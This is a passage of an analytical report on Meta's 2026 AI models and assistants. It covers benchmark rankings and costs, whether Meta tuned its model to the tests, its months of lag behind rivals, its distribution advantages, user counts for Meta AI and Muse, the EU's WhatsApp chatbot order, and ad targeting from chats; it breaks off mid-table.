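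Rivals then moved further ahead. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on October 28, nine points above Argon. By November 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, slightly better than Carbon, came third the next day. Meta's only new model in November was the small Ember.

At least nine models from three companies now rank above Wonder Full. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, two points more than the ordinary Wonder, so Meta may also be behind one Chinese developer.

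Meta does better on some narrower tests. On AutomationBench, which the software company Zapier created, Wonder scored about 68%, level with GPT-6 Astra and ten points behind Gemini 4 Argon. Wonder Full had the best score on GDP.pdf, a test from the data company Surge AI, although GPT-6 Astra had also scored 33% in September, so the lead is tiny. In July Spark 1.1 topped the leaderboards of two tests of agents, MCP Atlas and JobBench, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. (Scale AI runs the MCP Atlas leaderboard, and Meta owns 49% of Scale, so that result is less independent than it looks.)

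These tests mostly involve using software tools and reading documents, which are useful skills for a personal assistant. They are weak evidence that Meta leads in programming or science.

Cost is where Meta's position has changed most. These are the costs of an average task on version 5, at maximum effort:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
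| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 |

In September, Spark 1.3 was the cheapest model at its level, at $0.55 per task on the easier tests used then. Wonder is poor value by comparison. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 11 points higher for less than a fifth of the cost, so a developer would need a specific reason to choose Wonder, such as its skill with a particular type of document.

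Ember is excellent value, partly because of how Meta prices repeated text. At every step, an agent sends the model the whole history of its work again, and developers charge less for text the model has already processed. This repeated text makes up most of the cost of the index's agent tasks. Ember and Haiku have the same basic prices, but Meta charges 60% less for repeated text, and Ember writes about a third as much as Haiku, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

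That article also includes an index of programming agents, which tests each model in its own developer's software. Ember scored 46 in Muse Code, while Haiku scored 37 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 31 in Codex. Ember's main weakness is knowledge. It answered only 21% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, compared with Haiku's 35%, mostly because it declined to answer nearly two-thirds of them.

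### Did Meta tune Wonder to the tests?

Some developers who tried Wonder on 3D game demos complained that Meta had tuned it to benchmarks. Meta, however, said the Wonder models did especially well on unfamiliar tasks, and on launch day Wang told Fried that they were "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world".

People who make this complaint may mean that Meta trained Wonder on the test questions themselves, which would be cheating, or that it trained Wonder on large numbers of similar tasks, which every leading developer does to some extent. Training on similar tasks makes a model better at them, but its scores then exaggerate how good it is at everything else. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers know much more about raising scores than about making meaningful tests.

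A bad 3D game is weak evidence of either. Making a good one takes visual judgment and a feel for movement, which no test in the index measures directly. An honestly trained model could therefore score well and still make ugly games. People are also more likely to post a funny failure than an ordinary success. The complaint would be stronger if rival models with similar scores made much better games from the same instructions.

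The change to version 5 offers some evidence, since tuning should help less on private tests. Wonder lost eight points, while Claude Opus 5.5 lost none and GPT-6 Astra gained four, as the critics would predict. But Kimi K3.1 Pro also lost about nine points, and the best few models score far higher than the rest on the new science test. Version 5 also removed a scientific programming test on which Spark 1.1 had ranked third. So Wonder may have lost points simply because the new mix of tests suits it less.

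Ember's results fit the complaint a little better. It ties with Claude Haiku 5.5 overall, but beats it on two tests with public questions (GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0) and loses to it on two private ones (FrontierCode and AA-Briefcase). But Ember also does very well on AutomationBench, which is private. And in Meta's own results, Haiku scores 39% on Terminal-Bench with the best available software around it, up from 33% in Artificial Analysis's test and close to Ember's 41%. A few tests of a smaller model also aren't enough to show that the complaint is true of Wonder.

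Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Artificial Analysis removed the public questions from AA-Omniscience in October, after Wonder came out. Someone could test Wonder and its rivals on those questions and on private ones of similar difficulty. If only Wonder did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, Meta's training data probably contained the public ones.

That would detect leaked questions but not training on similar tasks. To detect such training, testers would need kinds of work that nobody had made into a benchmark before October 12, and building games would be a good choice. They could write 50 descriptions of games, have each model build every game several times, and ask players to rate the results without knowing which model made them. If players rated Wonder's games well below those of models with the same index score, the developers' complaint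 would be right in the sense that matters to customers.

### How many months behind?

Meta's lag behind the first rival to reach the same score, on the same version of the index, shrank during 2026:

- **Spark 1.1** matched GPT-5.4 on July 9. GPT-5.4 was already out on April 8, so the lag was at least three months.
- **Spark 1.3** matched GPT-5.6 Sol on September 2. Sol came out around July 9, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), which makes the lag about two months. Claude Fable 5 was out by then too and scored a point higher, so Meta's lag behind Anthropic was at least as long.
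- **Wonder Full** came close to Claude Opus 5.5 on October 12. Opus 5.5 was not yet on the index on September 4, so the lag was less than six weeks.

By this measure Meta was catching up quickly, but it looks worse on version 5. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on that version when Artificial Analysis tested it on September 3. By December 5, Meta had released no model that scored above 50, so it was already three months behind GPT-6 Astra, and the lag will grow until Meta releases a better model.

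Spark 1.3 matched OpenAI's best model of July, and Wonder, Meta's best model, is better than Spark 1.3 on the new tests. Wonder is therefore probably better than anything OpenAI had in July, which would put Meta at most five months behind the leader as of December 5.

Meta therefore seems to be three to five months behind the leader, with three or four more likely than five. On version 4.3, where Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model known to have beaten Wonder Full, the same calculation would give two to three months. Both figures cover a mixture of skills, and Meta is probably closer to the leader in office work and further behind in science.

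Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led Epoch's index of AI capability for about a year from March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. On the Artificial Analysis index, first place went from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, then to Gemini 4 Carbon and then to Claude Fable 5.2 in less than eleven weeks. Meta could regain its October position with one good release, and could lose it again just as quickly.

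These comparisons cover only released models. The leading labs also have stronger unreleased models, and Meta may have one too. If Anthropic or OpenAI keeps its best model private for two months longer than Meta does, Meta's real lag is two months longer than its lag in public scores. This extra lag would matter most if the labs are using their private models to build the next ones.

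## Why would a large existing user base help an AI developer?

A company that already reaches many users can spread a new product more easily, which is called a distribution advantage. Its model could trail the best by three to five months and still become the one most people use, if few of them notice the difference and it is already in an app they open every day.

Zuckerberg has made this argument throughout Meta's AI push. In January 2025, he predicted that an AI assistant would reach more than 1 billion people that year and said a service of that size "usually develops a durable long-term advantage", according to Fortune (2025). That July, Fortune quoted him saying that researchers were excited to join Meta because it could build leading models and deliver them to billions of people.

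The technology analyst Benedict Evans argues in *How will OpenAI compete?* that when customers can't tell products apart, early leads in adoption tend not to last, and companies compete on brand and distribution instead. To a typical user, every chatbot is a box to type in and a box with the answer. Evans notes that 80% of ChatGPT's users sent it fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or less than three a day on average, and that only 5% paid. People who use a chatbot this little have little reason to notice small differences between products, and little habit to keep them from switching. Meta's assistant was gaining users when Evans wrote in early 2026, even though people in the industry had dismissed Llama 4 as a fiasco.

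Many people compare OpenAI to Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s. Microsoft included its own browser with Windows and took the market from Netscape, although the two browsers were hard to tell apart. In this comparison, Google and Meta are in Microsoft's position.

### What reach can do

Meta can put a button for its assistant inside WhatsApp without paying anyone, while a start-up has to buy ads and may well buy them from Meta. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2026 that people already used Meta AI more in WhatsApp than anywhere else, according to a transcript from Meta (2026). He also planned to use Meta's post recommendation systems to show new apps to the people most likely to want them. Meta can also keep competitors out of its apps. In October 2025 it changed WhatsApp's business rules to exclude general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT starting in January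 2026, and the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation.

Default settings are a stronger form of placement, because people get the default by doing nothing. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android phones. Meta can make its assistant the default in its own apps and glasses, but Apple and Google control which assistant opens when someone holds down a button on a phone. Quartz argues that distribution favors Google, noting that Samsung expected to have AI features on 800 million mobile devices in 2026, most of them powered by Gemini. Reach is an advantage only over companies that lack it, so it helps Meta much more against OpenAI and Anthropic than against Google.

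Meta also knows a lot about its users. An assistant with access to information about someone's friends, interests and plans could suggest a better birthday present for their sister. People can connect the Muse assistant to their Instagram and Facebook accounts, according to Sources. But WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so that Meta can't read them, and Google has many people's email and calendars, which are probably more useful for running errands. Any assistant can also learn about its users from their conversations with it.

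More use could improve the models, since people correct wrong answers and rephrase questions that didn't work. Evidence from web search suggests this gain can be small. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, whose research on search defaults is described below, estimated that if Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had all of Google's data on searches and clicks, people would click on a result in 24.8% of searches instead of 23.5%. Each doubling of the data adds about the same small amount, so each further gain takes about twice as much additional data as the one before. The researchers call this estimate speculative, and a language model may learn more from a conversation than a search engine does from a click.

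Photos and videos may be more valuable. When asked on Cheeky Pint whether having so many gave Meta an advantage in training models that understand images, Zuckerberg said, "It's very helpful." They come from apps people already use, so Meta has this benefit even if nobody opens its assistant.

Meta's apps already connect people to the businesses an AI agent would need to deal with. People and businesses have more than 1 billion active conversations a day on its messaging services, according to Meta (2025). By July 2026, more than 1 million businesses a week were using Meta's agents to answer customers or make sales. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, lets customers choose a car, see the price, book and pay in one WhatsApp conversation with one of these agents.

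Finally, advertising can pay for free use. Evans says OpenAI began selling ads partly to cover the cost of serving the 90% or more of its users who don't pay, and partly to give them better models. Meta already has advertisers. Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) reports that Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. But Meta still charges users $20 to $100 a month for a subscription to use Muse Wonder in the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Meta Launches AI Model To Power Digital Assistants* (2026).

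### From reach to regular users

These benefits affect different stages of adoption. Placement and defaults mainly lead people to try a product, while personal data and useful connections give them reasons to keep using it. A simple model separates the stages:

regular users = people reached × share who try it × share who stay

*Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta reaches 3.64 billion people a day. The other numbers in this table are invented to show how the model works.

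| Case | People reached | Share who try | Share who stay | Regular users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, weak product | 3.64 billion | 30% | 10% | 109 million |
| Meta, weak product that everyone tries | 3.64 billion | 100% | 10% | 364 million |
| Meta, much better product | 3.64 billion | 30% | 46% | 502 million |
| Rival that 1 billion people try | – | – | 50% | 500 million |

In the first case, slightly more people try Meta's product than the rival's, but the rival ends up with almost five times as many regular users. Meta couldn't close that gap with promotion alone, because even if everyone it reached tried the product, it would have only 364 million regular users. It would have to persuade more of the people who tried it to keep using it.

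The model overstates the benefit of promotion because it treats the share of users who try the assistant and the share of those who stay as independent. The people who try a product first are usually the most interested in it. If Meta pushed another 30% of its users into trying the assistant and only 3% of them stayed, it would gain 33 million regular users, not another 109 million.

Meta's reach also lets it cheaply ask people to try again, which the model leaves out. Suppose everyone who left returns for each new version and 10% of them stay each time. After three versions, Meta would have kept 27% of the people who tried it, or 296 million. That is optimistic, since many people won't give a disappointing product a third chance. But a start-up would have to pay to win back each of those people, while most of them use Meta's apps again the next day anyway.

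Announcements usually give the number of people who tried a product, such as the 10 million Muse accounts Zuckerberg announced in October. Weekly users are a more useful measure. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, from a few weeks after launch, put that number at 3 million.

### What happened when Meta promoted other products

Meta has often copied a rival's product and shown it to its own users. The results have varied widely:

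| Product | Launch | Similar to | Where Meta put it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram Stories | 2016 | Snapchat | Top of Instagram's main screen | 200 million daily users within nine months |
| IGTV | 2018 | YouTube | Button on Instagram's main screen, and a separate app | Instagram removed the button in 2020 and dropped the name in 2021 |
| Lasso | 2018 | TikTok | Separate app | Closed in 2020 |
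| Reels | 2020 | TikTok | Inside Instagram, then Facebook | Revenue of more than $50 billion a year by October 2025 |
| Threads | 2023 | Twitter | Separate app, with Instagram accounts and promotion | 500 million monthly users by July 2026 |
| Celebrity AI characters | 2023 | Character.AI | Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp | Closed in less than a year |

By April 2017, Instagram Stories, which are photos and videos that disappear after a day, had more daily users than all of Snapchat, which had invented the format. Lasso and Reels are a better comparison, because Meta copied TikTok with both. People had to download Lasso separately and it had to build its own audience, while Reels appeared inside Instagram, which more than a billion people already used and where creators could bring their existing followers. India had also banned TikTok just before Reels came out, so placement wasn't the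 only difference. The Reels revenue figure in MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) also includes money that Meta would have earned anyway from other posts people would have looked at instead.

Prominent placement in a popular app doesn't guarantee that people will even try a new product. The clearest example is IGTV, Instagram's service for longer vertical videos. It had a button on Instagram's home screen for a year and a half, but Instagram removed the button because very few people tapped it. To use IGTV, people had to leave the feed they had come to see, for a kind of video that few creators were making.

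Threads was better at getting people to try it than at keeping them. More than 100 million people signed up within five days, helped by being able to log in with an Instagram account and follow the same people. Within weeks, Zuckerberg told staff that more than half had stopped using it. Meta kept improving the app and showing Threads posts to Instagram users, and Threads passed 150 million daily users in October 2025. By July 2026, it had 500 million monthly users, about a sixth of Instagram's 3 billion. This took three years, during which many people were also looking to leave Twitter. Even then, Meta (2026) did not expect Threads to contribute much to its 2026 revenue growth.

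The successful products had something in common besides placement. They fitted into what people already did on Instagram, and they could start with the friends, creators or followers who were already there. The Facebook phone and Horizon Worlds required people to buy a device, and the celebrity characters gave them little reason to come back after the first conversation. (These are only a few cases, though, and it is easy to find a pattern in them afterwards.)

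An AI assistant fits the pattern only partly. It needs no new device and can appear in a user's chat list alongside friends. But people open WhatsApp to talk to each other, and an assistant can't inherit followers the way Threads did. *Meta keeps trying to make digital assistants happen* (Hutchinson, 2026) suggests that Meta also has a poor record with assistants. In 2015 Meta began testing one called M in Messenger, with human staff handling many of the requests, and it closed M in 2018 without offering it to most users.

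### Paying people to use Bing

Web search is a good place to study defaults because the main products are free, similar and easy to switch between. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 field experiment with American computer users, nearly all of whom used Google. A browser extension recorded which search engine they used, and 1,461 people kept it installed until the experiment ended, two months after the first survey.

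The researchers divided the Google users at random into four groups:

- A control group learned how to change its bookmarks, which had no effect on its searches.
- An active choice group had to say which search engine it wanted as its default, and received help in setting it.
- A default change group could earn $10 by making Bing the default for two days. Nobody reminded these people to change back.
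- A switch bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. After that, these people had to choose a default again, without any payment.

Only 1.2% of the active choice group chose Bing. This suggests that most Google users stayed because they believed Google was better, not because changing a setting took effort.

But that belief was partly mistaken. When the researchers offered Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, 58% did, and 33% of those who switched then chose to keep it. In a later survey of those who had kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

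The default change group shows the effect of inattention. Four weeks after the first survey, Bing had 40% of searches in this group, which had been paid for only two days, compared with 22% in the switch bonus group, which had been paid for two weeks. The default change group used Bing more because nobody had made them choose again. When the researchers asked those who still used Bing why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing.

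Allcott and colleagues then used these results to estimate the effects of different policies. They classed 34% of users as permanently inattentive, meaning they keep whatever default they start with. Making people choose a search engine when they install Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points, but many people would then use a search engine they liked less.

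The participants were paid survey-takers using desktop computers, so the exact numbers may not apply to phones, let alone chatbots, but the general findings are still useful. People underestimate products they haven't tried, which helps Meta because it can get many people to try Meta AI. But the people who changed their minds had agreed to do at least 90% of their searches on Bing for two weeks. Someone who asks Meta AI one question in WhatsApp learns much less about it, so 33% is probably far too high an estimate of how many would keep using it.

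Users' inattention helps Meta less than it seems to. Changing the default search engine works because people keep typing in the same place and get results from a different company. A button in WhatsApp doesn't redirect people who open the ChatGPT app out of habit. ChatGPT is already their default, so their inattention helps OpenAI keep them.

Meta's reach should therefore matter most among people who have no such habit. Evans put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million to 900 million in early 2026, when Meta's apps reached about 3.5 billion people a day. Even if every ChatGPT user also used Meta's apps, about 2.6 billion of Meta's daily users weren't using ChatGPT in a typical week. Some of them have since started using it or another assistant, and others may not want one.

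### Does an assistant need your friends?

People stay on WhatsApp because their friends are there, and each person who joins makes it more useful to the others. This network effect explains much of Meta's success. But an AI assistant works just as well for someone whose friends all use a different one. In a May presentation, Evans (2026) said that AI models have no network effects and called this crucial. An assistant that remembers its user is harder to leave, but it doesn't become more useful when other people join.

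If this is right, Meta's reach can attract users but not keep them. Zuckerberg responds that messaging apps will become more important as people deal with many agents. Someone's agent might work with a friend's agent to arrange dinner, or negotiate with a shop's agent. More users would then attract more businesses, which would make the assistant more useful.

Evans doubts that such plans will work for any company. He argues that businesses want to keep control of their customers and that "no-one wants to be someone else's dumb API call." The grocery delivery service Instacart earns all its profit from showing ads, which an agent placing an order would skip. A business that does cooperate can also easily connect to several assistants. Movida's customers can use its booking agent without using Meta's assistant, so the growth of business agents doesn't show that people want the assistant.

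### How good is good enough?

The Bing experiment gives some reason to doubt that people choose the best assistant, so placement may matter. The researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page for some participants, which put the best links at the bottom. These participants rated Bing lower, but its share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The true drop could have been as large as 9 points.

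Quartz suggests that people go elsewhere, however prominent the button is, until an assistant reaches "the point at which the default stops feeling like a compromise". They then start to choose the default because it is convenient. Meta's experience is consistent with this. The number of people using Meta AI each day rose by 60% after Meta rebuilt it with Muse Spark, while its apps hadn't gained nearly that many users. Better placement of the rebuilt assistant may also have contributed to the rise.

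An agent that spends someone's money also has to meet a higher standard of quality than an assistant that suggests a recipe. As assistants do more, quality may therefore matter more to ordinary users, which would make Meta's large user base less of an advantage just as its models are improving.

### Who chooses AI for work?

Employers buy much of the AI that people use at work. A bank choosing a programming agent cares about security, reliability and whether the agent works with its existing software, not how many people use Instagram. Meta seems to accept that it needs a separate effort to win these customers. In September 2026 it announced Meta Enterprise Platform, a business unit under a newly hired executive, CJ Desai (Meta, 2026).

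Meta's reach is more useful with small businesses, which often find their customers through its apps and have no department to compare AI suppliers. By July 2026, more than 9 million of them were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads. Employees can also ask their employer for the assistant they already use at home, but that helps Meta only if the assistant is Meta's.

Even a clear win among consumers might be worth less than it sounds. Evans points out that Microsoft beat Netscape, but that the win mattered little because other companies, including Facebook, created the websites and services where people spent their time and money.

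## Has Meta's reach brought people to its AI assistant?

Meta now offers two AI assistants. The older one, Meta AI, answers questions and makes pictures inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Muse, which shares its name with Meta's models, is a personal agent that shops, sends emails and books travel. Meta's reach has brought Meta AI a huge number of users, many of whom probably use it only occasionally. Muse has far fewer users, but they chose to download a separate app to get it.

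### A billion users

Meta announced Meta AI in September 2023 and released it first in the United States, where people could message it directly or bring it into a group chat. In April 2024, Meta added it to the search bars of its four main apps. People searching for a friend or a video now saw an invitation to ask the assistant something, and many complained that they couldn't turn it off.

Zuckerberg put Meta AI's monthly users at 400 million in August 2024, 700 million in January 2025 and 1 billion in May 2025. That October he told investors that "more than a billion" people used it each month, according to TheFly's *Meta says capital expenditures dollar growth will be notably larger in FY26*.

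Meta released a separate Meta AI app on April 29, 2025. By mid-June people had downloaded it about 6.5 million times, according to the research firm Appfigures. Even if every download brought in a different person, the app accounted for less than 1% of the billion. Nearly all the others must have used Meta AI inside Meta's older apps or on its website.

### What counts as a user?

Meta announced these totals without explaining which actions counted. A person who taps a suggested question under a video once in a month, even by accident, may count as one monthly user, just like someone who gets homework help every evening.

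The number of people using Muse depends on what counts as use. A few weeks after its launch, more than 4 million people a week were using it "in some way", but only a little over 3 million gave it at least one prompt, according to internal data seen by The Information. So roughly a quarter of the 4 million didn't prompt it that week. That share is probably larger for an assistant in a search bar.

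The length of the period matters even more. Suppose 2 billion people see a Meta AI button, and each has a 2% chance of using it on any given day, whatever they did the day before. The counts would be:

- 40 million users a day
- 264 million users a week, since 1 − 0.98⁷ is about 13%
- 909 million users a month, since 1 − 0.98³⁰ is about 45%

If the same 40 million people used it every day instead, the daily, weekly and monthly counts would all be 40 million. Converting a monthly count into a weekly or daily one therefore requires knowing how often people come back.

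In August 2024 Zuckerberg said Meta AI had 400 million monthly users and 185 million weekly users, or 46% of the monthly figure. If that ratio still held in May 2025, when Meta AI had 1 billion monthly users, about 460 million people used it weekly. OpenAI had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million that spring, so the two may have been fairly close by this measure. But most ChatGPT users had gone to its website or app to use it, while Meta AI's users were already in WhatsApp or Instagram for something else.

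### Comparing Meta AI with its rivals

The companies don't publish the same measure. These are some of their own counts, with the dates they apply to:

| Product | Users | Period | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | More than 1 billion | Month | October 2025 |
| Google's Gemini app | 750 million | Month | February 2026 |
| Microsoft's Copilot products | 150 million | Month | October 2025 |
| ChatGPT | 900 million | Week | February 2026 |
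| Muse (Meta's agent) | About 2.5 million | Day | October 2026 |

The rivals' counts are old and probably too low by now, because the market is growing so fast. Anthropic does not regularly publish a count for Claude.

Google and Meta both report monthly users for Gemini and Meta AI, but Google's figure leaves out the AI answers in its search results. Those answers had 2 billion monthly users in mid-2025 and are Google's closest equivalent to Meta AI in a search bar. If Google included them, its count would be well above Meta's.

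Estimates of phone app use allow a fairer comparison, because one firm applies the same method to every app. Similarweb estimated that 2.7 million people a day used the Meta AI app in October 2025, up from under 1 million one month earlier, after Meta added Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos. In March 2026, it estimated that about 250 million people a day used ChatGPT's app and about 11 million used Claude's. These estimates are five months apart, and they exclude use of Meta AI inside WhatsApp, where it is most popular. But they suggest that few people wanted Meta AI enough to open a separate app for it.

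Surveys avoid the companies' definitions by asking people what they use. In the fall of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked American teenagers about several chatbots. ChatGPT was far ahead, with 59% saying they used it, followed by Gemini with 23%, Meta AI with 20%, Copilot with 14% and Claude with 3%. In the same survey, 63% said they used Instagram. Meta AI was therefore a real competitor for third or even second place, but most teenagers who had it in an app on their phone didn't say they used it. (Some may have used it without knowing its name.)

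### Why did Gemini grow faster than Copilot?

Google and Microsoft also began with enormous reach, but their results were very different. Gemini had 350 million monthly users in March 2025, according to Google's figures from an antitrust trial. By October it had 650 million. Much of the growth came after late August, when Google released an image editor, nicknamed Nano Banana, that people used to make and share pictures. Google had owned Android and its search engine all along, so reach alone can't explain why growth sped up then, but it probably helped Google turn a popular feature into a large number of users.

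Microsoft put a Copilot button on the Windows taskbar and persuaded manufacturers to add a Copilot key to keyboards. Yet the newsletter Newcomer reported in April 2025 that Copilot's consumer version had been stuck at about 20 million weekly users for a year, while ChatGPT had grown to 400 million. Copilot ran mainly on OpenAI's models, so a worse model doesn't obviously explain the gap. ChatGPT was better known, and people were already in the habit of using it.

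Microsoft's reach was also poorly suited to bringing people to its chatbot. It is strongest on office computers, but people ask chatbots personal questions mostly on phones, where Microsoft controls neither the operating system nor the most popular apps. Meta has the apps but no phone operating system, so it is better placed than Microsoft but worse placed than Google, which has Android.

Gemini's monthly users also opened it less often than ChatGPT's did. In March 2025, about 10% of them opened it on a typical day by Google's count, compared with 27% for ChatGPT by Google's estimate. So Google's reach had brought many people to Gemini who had not yet made it a habit, and Meta AI may well have had the same problem.

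### Better models brought people back

Meta AI became more popular after Meta rebuilt it with Muse Spark in April 2026. Its app climbed from 57th to 5th in the US App Store within about a day. Daily users had risen 60% by July, and Zuckerberg said in October that the time each person spent with the assistant had doubled since April, according to a Chinese translation of that month's earnings call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026).

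If the gain in users lasted until October, total time spent with Meta AI roughly tripled in six months. But Zuckerberg gave no starting figure for users or minutes, so the total could still be small.

Three days after its September 8 launch in the United States, Meta's Muse had only about 83,000 iPhone downloads there, though that was enough to rank second on the App Store (Sunil, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*). By October 1 it had passed 5 million downloads, a level of uptake that Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, had recorded for only 23 other apps (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*).

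On October 21 Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and that about 25% of them used it "on any given day" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta says shopping is Muse’s primary use case*). That is about 2.5 million people a day, though not necessarily the same people each day. Facebook alone had 205 million daily users in the two countries at the end of 2023, so perhaps 1% of Meta's daily audience there used Muse on a given day.

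Zuckerberg also said Muse was keeping more than twice as large a share of its users as Threads had at the same stage. This is weak evidence that people value Muse, because many people soon gave up on Threads. How people use Muse is better evidence. More than a quarter use it for shopping, with an average order above $200, and others connect it to their email and calendars.

Muse has kept growing since then. *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026), an article from 金融界, gives Sensor Tower's estimate of 510,000 downloads a day over the latest 30 days, compared with 260,000 in the first 30. Those two periods alone add up to about 23 million downloads. Muse is now available in eight countries, including Japan, Mexico, Britain and Brazil. (The 700 million in the headline is Morgan Stanley's estimate of how many people in those countries are online, not of how many use Muse.)

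The growth came from the new countries. About 70% of recent downloads were international, which leaves roughly 150,000 a day for the United States. In the first month, the United States and Canada together had 260,000 a day. Downloads in Muse's original market have therefore probably fallen by a third or more, as often happens once the people most interested in an app have it.

Retention is more encouraging. Between September 20 and December 4, the share of new Muse users who came back after three days rose from 40% to 51%, and the share who came back after a week rose from 30% to 45%, compared with 43% for Facebook. The share who returned the next day stayed at 73%, so people's first impressions apparently didn't change much.

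Zuckerberg said the Muse Wonder model had improved answers and retention. But Meta planned to offer Wonder to paying subscribers first, so the model may not explain most of the improvement. Meta also kept changing the app, and people in the new countries may use it differently.

Meta has not yet used most of its reach to promote Muse, because the agent needs so much computing power that Meta could advertise it to far more people than it could serve. Zuckerberg told investors in October that he expected to make Muse at least ten times more efficient within a year and wanted it to serve billions of people eventually.

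### Keeping rivals out of WhatsApp

Companies connect their software to WhatsApp through a business interface, which lets an airline, for example, send boarding passes or answer questions automatically. OpenAI, Microsoft and several start-ups used the same interface to offer chatbots that people could message like any other contact.

In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to ban companies whose main product on the app was an AI assistant, starting on January 15, 2026. Other businesses, such as airlines, could still use AI to answer their customers. ChatGPT and Copilot left WhatsApp, where Meta AI is still available.

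Meta said it had built the interface for businesses to serve customers, that chatbots put a heavy load on its systems, and that people could find the chatbots in app stores and on the web. Meta also had a financial grievance, because WhatsApp charged businesses for some kinds of messages but not for replies to people who had written first, and nearly all of a chatbot's messages are such replies.

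Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta for putting Meta AI into WhatsApp without asking users. In November 2025 it widened the case to include the new terms, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend them while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area.

Meta then offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee of about 5 to 13 euro cents per message. A chatbot company would pay between €36 and €97 a year for a person who received two replies a day, and most people pay nothing for their chatbot. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

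On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days. The EU had last used such an emergency measure in an antitrust case in 2019, The Straits Times reported in *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual revenue. Meta said it would appeal and complained that the order let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free.

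The Commission has since published its full decision, which rejects Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified the ban, and that the fees restored real access (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The interim order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first. The Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

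Meta has a point about the largest rivals. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, but ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users when Meta announced the ban, and 900 million weekly users one month after it left WhatsApp. The ban was a much bigger threat to small companies such as Luzia, a Spanish start-up that built its audience on WhatsApp. Ribera said she was worried that companies might have to leave the market before a normal investigation could finish.

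Meta's position in the case is also in tension with Zuckerberg's prediction, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), that its messaging apps will become "increasingly important" for agents. If he is right, access to WhatsApp will be worth more to rivals in 2029 than it is now.

### Using conversations to choose ads

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see hiking groups or ads for boots. Meta can therefore profit even from people who use the assistant only occasionally, since one question about boots can show that someone wants a pair.

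Meta uses people's conversations with Meta AI to target ads. Users can opt out only by not talking to Meta AI, although they can adjust their general ad settings. Meta excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea at first. It also said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive subjects for this purpose.

Dozens of privacy and consumer groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop the plan. People tell a chatbot things they wouldn't post on Facebook, and Meta's list of protected subjects doesn't obviously cover a divorce or a gambling debt. In June 2025, reporters had also found that users of the Meta AI app were publishing medical and legal questions in its public feed, apparently without realizing that others could read them.

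Meta added incognito chats to WhatsApp and the Meta AI app in the second quarter of 2026, and says it can't read them. Zuckerberg promised a similar confidential mode for Muse in October. He also said users could connect Muse to Meta's other apps to personalize their posts and ads. If many people choose the confidential mode, Meta will learn less about what they want to buy and will depend more on fees and subscriptions to pay for Muse.

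## Has AI paid off for Meta, and can it afford the spending?

AI has almost certainly raised Meta's advertising income, but outsiders can't tell by how much. Meta still earns very little from selling AI itself. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent more on data centers and other equipment than the cash its whole business generated.

### How better predictions raise the price of an ad

Whenever Meta has room for an ad in someone's feed, it holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. They usually bid for a result, such as a sale. Meta multiplies each bid by its estimate of the chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, and the highest product wins. (Meta also adds a score for the quality of the ad, which the example below leaves out.)

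Suppose three advertisers compete to reach the same group of people. The table gives Meta's predictions for every 1,000 times it shows each ad, first from an old model and then from a better one.

| Advertiser | Bid | Old prediction | Value | New prediction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
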